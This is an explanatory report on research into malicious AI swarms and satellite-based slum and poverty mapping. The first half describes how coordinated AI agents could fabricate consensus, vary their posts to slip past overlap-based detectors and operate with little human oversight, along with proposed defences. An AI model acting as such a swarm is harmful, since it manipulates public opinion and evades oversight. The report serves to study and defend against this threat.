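The paper has 22 authors. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, is first and Cha is second. A note credits Schroeder and the last author, Jonas Kunst, with equal contributions. The names between Cha's and Kunst's are in alphabetical order, so Cha's position is deliberate and suggests that she contributed more than most of the others. But the Max Planck Society overstates her role in its 2026 report, which attributes the paper to authors "around" Cha.

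The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keeps lasting identities and memories,
- coordinates towards shared aims while varying its tone and content,
- adapts in real time to the reactions of people and platforms,
- operates with minimal human oversight, and
- can work across platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts relied on repetition and rigid scripts, which made them fairly easy to find. The table shows why variation matters by comparing three posts with an original, "The new tram will ruin the old market." Overlap is the number of distinct words two posts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two posts combined.

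| Post | Source | Overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|
| The new tram will ruin the old market. | Same operator, copied | 1.00 |
| My aunt sells fish there, and she'll lose her stall once the rails arrive. | Same operator, varied | 0.05 |
| The new café by the station is lovely. | Unconnected resident | 0.17 |

A detector that looks for high overlap catches the copy but rates the varied post as less suspicious than the harmless remark about a café. Software that compares meanings could link the two tram posts, but it would also link them to posts by every real trader worried about the market. The Telegram researchers in Bochum found many of their propaganda accounts through identical long texts, which a swarm would not post.

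Schroeder and colleagues mainly argue that AI agents can fabricate consensus. The agents like each other's posts and spread one story through communities that have little contact with each other. People often base their views more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence, so some of them adopt the story and repeat it. Readers then see it from many apparently separate sources.

The harm lies in the loss of independence. A crowd's average judgement can beat an expert's because individual errors cancel out, but only if people do not all make the same error. In standard statistics, if n estimates each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

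(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

With 100 independent estimates, r is 0 and the variance of their average falls to σ²/100. If r is 0.5, it falls only to about σ²/2, so averaging 100 people's estimates is about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. A swarm can do more damage than the formula implies, because its operator also chooses the direction of the error.

The paper distinguishes what has already happened from what could happen. Language models have changed deeply held beliefs in laboratory settings, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that attract few human visitors, apparently so that language models will be trained on them. The copying is good evidence of that aim, but weaker evidence that the network's operators have achieved it.

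The swarms are a projection, and so are most of the later harms, which range from mass harassment of journalists to public acceptance of postponed elections. Schroeder and colleagues call these pathways "conditional claims that may materialize" and add that people may protect themselves by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets.

### The 2016 objection

Past campaigns give some reason for doubt, and the paper itself cites the best-known one. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large Twitter operation aimed at Americans, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

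Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust, so opinions and votes do not fully measure its success. They add that people ran it by hand, which limited how much they could post and how quickly they could learn from the results, and that AI loosens both limits.

The second reply is stronger than the first, which would need separate evidence that distrust had grown, but it does not fully answer the objection either. The Russian posts reached few people outside a small group of users, and more posts would not by themselves change that. Swarms would have to get into communities that the 2016 accounts never reached. The paper gives reasons to think they could, such as software that maps social networks and tailors messages to each group, but describes no case in which they have.

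Evidence since then mostly concerns cost. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment. They also cite experiments in which small models on ordinary computers made political posts for different personas quicker and cheaper to write, though nobody has tested these in a real campaign. Propaganda has clearly become cheaper to produce, but it is still unknown whether this helps it change more minds.

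A swarm that evaded every detector would be missing from this record, so the absence of swarms from it is only modestly reassuring, and the threat is hard to study. The five-part definition does not help much, because outsiders cannot see how much human oversight a set of accounts has. The 2026 paper tries to make the idea testable by separating what a swarm is from the harm it may do. It also distinguishes swarms from people who write with AI and from centrally managed fake personas.

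### Proposed defences

Schroeder and colleagues want to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to detect, though they do not expect to stop every one. Platforms would continuously scan live traffic for patterns of coordination that independent users would rarely produce, and outsiders would audit the results in public. Like the Telegram team, they look at behaviour rather than at whether each post is true. Detection is difficult because real protest movements also coordinate in sudden bursts, and attackers could train a swarm to imitate one.

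They suggest testing detectors on simulated social networks of AI agents. Dong's research on personas is a reason for caution. If an assigned identity makes a model hostile to the other side, the simulated users may be more divided than real ones, and a detector tuned on them could misjudge ordinary arguments.

Users could also switch on "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let people hide them. The shields will sometimes mislabel real people's posts. The authors warn that people could falsely accuse opponents of being bots to discredit them, and that swarms could file false reports to manipulate the shields.

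Fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money, so a platform may gain little by removing them. The paper's proposed commercial measures would address this incentive by denying revenue to content that swarms spread, publishing audited figures on bot traffic, and barring rule-breaking platforms from app stores or advertising markets. Exclusion would be a serious threat to a small platform but harder to use against Google or Meta, which run large advertising markets themselves.

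The authors are most wary of their proposal for defensive agents that post clearly labelled corrections, because a government could use the same tools to suppress dissent. They would allow such agents only under independent oversight and only against verified manipulation.

### Mali and Ethiopia

Most English-language research on AI and disinformation covers events in the United States. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues focus on African countries with armed conflicts or partly democratic governments. Dong is the only one of the 15 authors at MPI-SP, and Cha is not an author.

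Their two cases differ in who organises the influence. In Mali, domestic and foreign groups compete in a fragmented media landscape with few effective gatekeepers. Ethiopia's government is better able to organise online campaigns supporting its own narratives. In both countries, people abroad are active in online politics, and fact-checkers face pressure to avoid sensitive political claims. The authors expect teams of people and AI to appear before autonomous swarms. Local staff would supply contacts, credibility and knowledge of the language, while the models would supply volume, translation and variation. Such a team would not meet the 2025 definition's requirement of minimal oversight, but the authors consider it the more immediate danger.

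In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Radio was the most widely used source of news across 38 countries surveyed in 2024 and 2025. This limits how many people a swarm could reach directly and gives governments time to prepare. But many journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders are online, and what they read there makes its way into radio programmes and conversation. By the time a fabricated story reaches listeners, the clues that a machine wrote it may have disappeared, and a correction posted online may never reach them.

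## Mapping poverty from satellite images, 2023 to 2026

Cha's groups in Korea and Bochum have used satellite images to estimate poverty in places where few people are online or where the government publishes almost nothing. The images cover these places even when researchers can't get tweets or survey answers from the people who live there.

Censuses and household surveys are the usual sources of poverty data, but they are slow and expensive. In *A human-machine collaborative approach measures economic development using satellite imagery*, Ahn, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported that 53 countries had held no agricultural census for 15 years and that 17 had no population census data for the same period. Slums can change much faster than that. In *Deep Learning for Slum Mapping in Remote Sensing Images*, Raj, Mitra and Sinha (2024) note that most countries count their people only once a decade.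 Old figures can also misdirect money. South Africa allocates urban development funds using census data that it updates every ten years, according to *Mapping informal settlements with AI* by UNITAC, a United Nations technology programme for cities.

North Korea releases almost no economic statistics, and its last official county population figures date from 2008. Economists often use light at night as a substitute, but more than half of the country appears completely dark in night-time satellite images, partly because electricity is scarce.

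### Scoring North Korea without statistics

A model that estimates poverty from images is normally trained on data from places where surveys have already measured it. Ahn and colleagues replaced the survey data with human judgement. Their study appeared in October 2023 and is part of Cha's earlier work at KAIST and IBS.

The team divided North Korea into 32,578 squares, each about 2.45 km wide, and used software to sort the satellite images of them into 23 clusters of similar-looking images. Ten economists, satellite image specialists and North Korean defectors then ranked the clusters by how developed they appeared. They could place one cluster above, below or level with another, or call the two incomparable. Most finished within two hours.

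Suppose someone places forest below both a farming village and a mining settlement, and a city above both, but cannot compare the village with the mining settlement. This gives two chains, forest–village–city and forest–mine–city. The researchers combined the ten rankings and trained a neural network to give each image a score between 0 and 1 that rises along every chain. Either the village or the mining settlement may score higher.

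The training maximises Spearman's correlation between the network's scores and the order of the clusters. Cha had used the same measure to compare Twitter rankings. Ranks change in jumps, which ordinary training cannot handle, so the team used a smooth approximation. The network learns which visible features go with a higher rank, so it can give different scores to two images from the same cluster.

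The researchers had no income data to check the scores against, so they compared them with the floor area of buildings, the number of companies named in North Korean news and the population density in 2008. The correlation with building area was 0.77 across individual squares. A network trained on another country's data and then applied to North Korea reached only 0.50. The researchers' method did about as well in Nepal, Myanmar, Cambodia, Bangladesh and Laos, where official statistics were available.

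The 0.77 figure is weaker evidence about poverty than it looks. The ten people tended to rank images with more buildings and roads higher, so a network trained on their rankings should agree with a map of buildings. Company counts and population are more independent checks, but they also largely follow the location of towns and, like the building map, don't measure household income or food consumption.

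Between 2016 and 2019, scores rose mainly in and around Pyongyang. Zones that the state had designated for tourism or farming also did better than other areas, with an estimated relative gain of about 35% for tourism zones. The Kalma tourist project in Wonsan was among the sites that changed most visibly. New hotels raise an area's score whether or not the people living nearby become richer. Ahn and colleagues describe the score as a measure of development visible from above, and they do not claim that economic sanctions caused the regional differences.

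### Finding slums in a new city

While the North Korean scores compare areas within one country, the department's later work traces the edges of slums and tries to do so in cities where nobody has labelled any. *Generalizable Slum Detection from Satellite Imagery with Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this called GRAM. Four of the five authors, including Cha, give MPI-SP as an affiliation. According to the website of Jeasurk Yang, a geographer and one of the four, Yang worked in Cha's group from 2024 to 2026 and the paper won an award for AI with social impact at AAAI, a leading AI conference.

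A model trained to detect slums in one city often fails in another because roofs, materials and street layouts differ. In the images, slums in Cape Town and Dar es Salaam look light grey and squarish, while those in Nairobi and Kampala are browner and more rectangular. The team collected 2.7 million image tiles from 12 cities in Africa, Asia and Latin America, with each pixel covering about 1.2 metres. Geographers had labelled only about 87,000 of the tiles, so another model labelled the rest.

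GRAM has a shared network, which learns what slums have in common, such as densely packed roofs. Inside it are small sub-models called experts, 12 in each layer that uses them. Each training city has its own gate, which scores the experts for every patch of an image and picks the best two. The network combines their outputs as

output = α₁E₁(z) + α₂E₂(z),

where z is the network's description of the patch, E₁ and E₂ are the chosen experts, and the weights α₁ and α₂ add up to 1. *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the experts city-specific, but any city can use any of them. Training only encourages different cities to choose different ones. It does so by increasing the mutual information between city d and expert e,

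I(d; e) = Σ P(d, e) × log[ P(d, e) / (P(d) × P(e)) ],

which is zero when the choice of expert does not depend on the city at all.

To adapt to a city without labels, GRAM goes through four steps:

1. A separate classifier finds the training city that the new images most resemble. It chose Cape Town for Dar es Salaam and Maputo, and Nairobi for Kampala.
2. GRAM marks the slums in each image using that city's gate.
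3. It marks them again with the gates of the other 11 cities and measures how well the results agree with the first attempt.
4. It keeps the half of the images with the most agreement and trains further on its own answers for them.

Agreement does not guarantee that an answer is right. If all 12 gates make the same mistake, the last step reinforces it.

### What a score of 0.86 means

The researchers measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both the model and the correct map mark as slum, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. Suppose the model and the correct map each mark 100 pixels, and 92 of these are the same. Together they mark 100 + 100 − 92 = 108 pixels, so the IoU is 92/108, or about 0.85.

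GRAM's mean IoU, averaged over three African cities, is 0.88. *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 0.86, which is the figure for Dar es Salaam alone. Mean IoU averages the score for slums with the score for all other land, which covers most of each city and is easier to classify correctly. An appendix to the preprint (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores for slums separately.

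| City | Ordinary model, slums only | Experts without adaptation, slums only | GRAM, slums only | GRAM, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dar es Salaam | 0.476 | 0.659 | 0.752 | 0.859 |
| Kampala | 0.490 | 0.645 | 0.762 | 0.870 |
| Maputo | 0.733 | 0.862 | 0.873 | 0.907 |

In the worked example, a slum score of 0.75 would mean an overlap of 86 pixels instead of 92. This is still a good result for cities the model had not been trained on, and a large improvement on the ordinary model. In all three cities, the experts contributed more of the improvement than the adaptation. GRAM's lead over the best other adaptation method was wide in Dar es Salaam (0.752 against 0.585) but negligible in Kampala and Maputo.

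The agreement check seems to help. In Dar es Salaam, the mean IoU fell from 0.859 to 0.818 when GRAM trained on all its own predictions, and to 0.463 when it trained on only the most confident ones. A model can evidently be very confident and wrong in an unfamiliar city. Training without the mutual information term lowered the score to 0.734.

Lee and colleagues also used GRAM to track slums over time. They estimated that slums made up 35.3% of Maputo in 2016 and 41.2% in 2023. The estimated share fell in Dar es Salaam from 17.3% in 2015 to 12.6% in 2022, and rose slightly in Kampala from 8.4% in 2015 to 8.6% in 2023.

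The reported slum growth in Kampala is too small to rely on. In a test there, GRAM found 85.3% of the slum pixels, and 87.7% of the pixels it marked were correct, so it underestimated the slum area by about 3%. That error is roughly 0.2% of the city's area, which is as large as the reported growth. It may not cancel out between years, because GRAM's accuracy in Kampala varied with the date of the images. The changes in Maputo and Dar es Salaam are much larger and more likely to be real.

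### The 12-city evaluation

Hou and colleagues, at Wuhan University, object that GRAM needs very detailed images and heavy computation, which limits its use worldwide. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment on two consumer graphics cards, which is modest for a research project, but the computation would grow with every city added. The images may be the bigger obstacle. In *Mapping Informal Settlements in Developing Countries using Machine Learning* (2019), Gram-Hansen, Helber and colleagues used coarser images because detailed ones cost more than many governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) could afford.

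The Wuhan team tried a cheaper source, Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations, which describes each 10-metre square of land with 64 numbers a year. The researchers trained small models to find slums from these numbers in the 12 cities used to train GRAM, with GRAM's maps as the correct answers. The study therefore tests AlphaEarth and cannot show how accurate GRAM is. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in GRAM's maps could go unnoticed in their evaluation.

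Their results are more useful as a warning about testing. The best model reached an F1 of 0.763 when they scattered the test pixels at random among the training pixels, but only 0.538 when they tested it on separate blocks of the same city, probably because neighbouring pixels look alike and make a random test too easy. Adding images from other years raised the score to 0.616, while training only on other cities gave 0.500.

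Under the best of these training schemes, F1 ranged from 0.76 in Karachi, where slums cover about 23% of the study area, to 0.11 in Colombo, where they cover 1.4%. It was 0.26 in Rio de Janeiro and 0.21 in Cape Town. Even in the six cities that the team considered usable, the estimated slum area was off by anywhere from 15% in Port-au-Prince to 88% in Mumbai.

GRAM passed a stricter test, because the researchers held three whole cities out of training. But slums are much more common in those cities than in Colombo, and each had a similar-looking African city in the training data. When the researchers used the gates of less similar cities for Kampala, the slum score dropped from 0.759 to an average of 0.605. GRAM could score as low or lower on a city that resembles none of the 12 training cities, and nobody could detect this without local labels.

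### What an image leaves out

The United Nations defines a slum as a settlement that lacks at least one basic condition, such as durable housing, enough living space, safe water and sanitation, or secure tenure. A satellite can show roofs and crowding, but not whether the water is safe or whether a family has a legal right to stay. *Because space matters*, a framework for distinguishing slums from other urban areas, rates satellite images as better than household surveys for assessing the layout of lanes but worse for assessing the durability of building materials. In the Wuhan study, location data for services such as banks, schools and clinics improved the estimates of slum density more than any other single addition.

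*Poverty mapping in Mongolia with AI-based Ger detection reveals urban slums persist* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that Cha co-authored, used gers, the round felt tents of Mongolian herders, as a sign of urban poverty. Gers are clearly visible but can be an ambiguous sign, because a ger may house a poor family on the edge of a city without sewers, but it is also a traditional home that people may choose.

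Changes are even harder to interpret. The slum area in Dar es Salaam could have shrunk because residents improved their houses or because the authorities demolished them, and GRAM's percentages would look the same either way. Ahn and colleagues warn that studies based on overhead images miss people's daily lives, and say policymakers must also take those experiences into account.

### Aid, eviction and surveillance

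Aid agencies can use maps of slums to decide where to install water pipes, but city governments can use the same maps to decide where to demolish homes. In its description of SLUMAP, a project that maps African slums, the Belgian science policy office BELSPO (2022) says such maps must not be used against communities, for example in land disputes or forced evictions. People without secure tenure are the most exposed. City officials already know about large, old slums, so a new map adds the most risk for recent settlements missing from official records. Aid agencies are also most likely to miss those settlements, so it is hard to remove the risk without losing the benefit.

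SLUMAP's maps use squares of 100 by 100 metres, too coarse to show individual homes. That gives households some privacy but little protection from eviction, since a government clearing a neighbourhood only needs to know where it is. GRAM's maps are far more detailed, and the team has released them for all 15 cities, with 215,148 settlement areas outlined. It presents them as a way to direct resources to the areas in greatest need. Lee and colleagues do not discuss eviction, surveillance or safeguards, although the department's stated aims include protecting privacy.

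The North Korean study does raise concerns about privacy and "dual use", meaning that the method could also be used for harm. For example, the researchers report that their model detected subtle changes to roofs and roads at the Nyongbyon nuclear research centre that people would struggle to see. This ability could help arms inspectors, but it could also help an army choose targets. Ahn and colleagues call for "proper safeguards and standards" without specifying any. Possible measures include making public maps coarser, limiting access to detailed maps to named purposes, and consulting residents before publication. The first two would do little about GRAM's existing maps, which anyone can download.

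Neither the North Korean study nor the GRAM paper reports that an NGO or public body has used its results. The Wuhan team reused GRAM's maps, but for research. According to the World Bank, Mozambique has used a similar method in practice. It combined census data with satellite images to find people in economic hardship after COVID-19, then sent them support.
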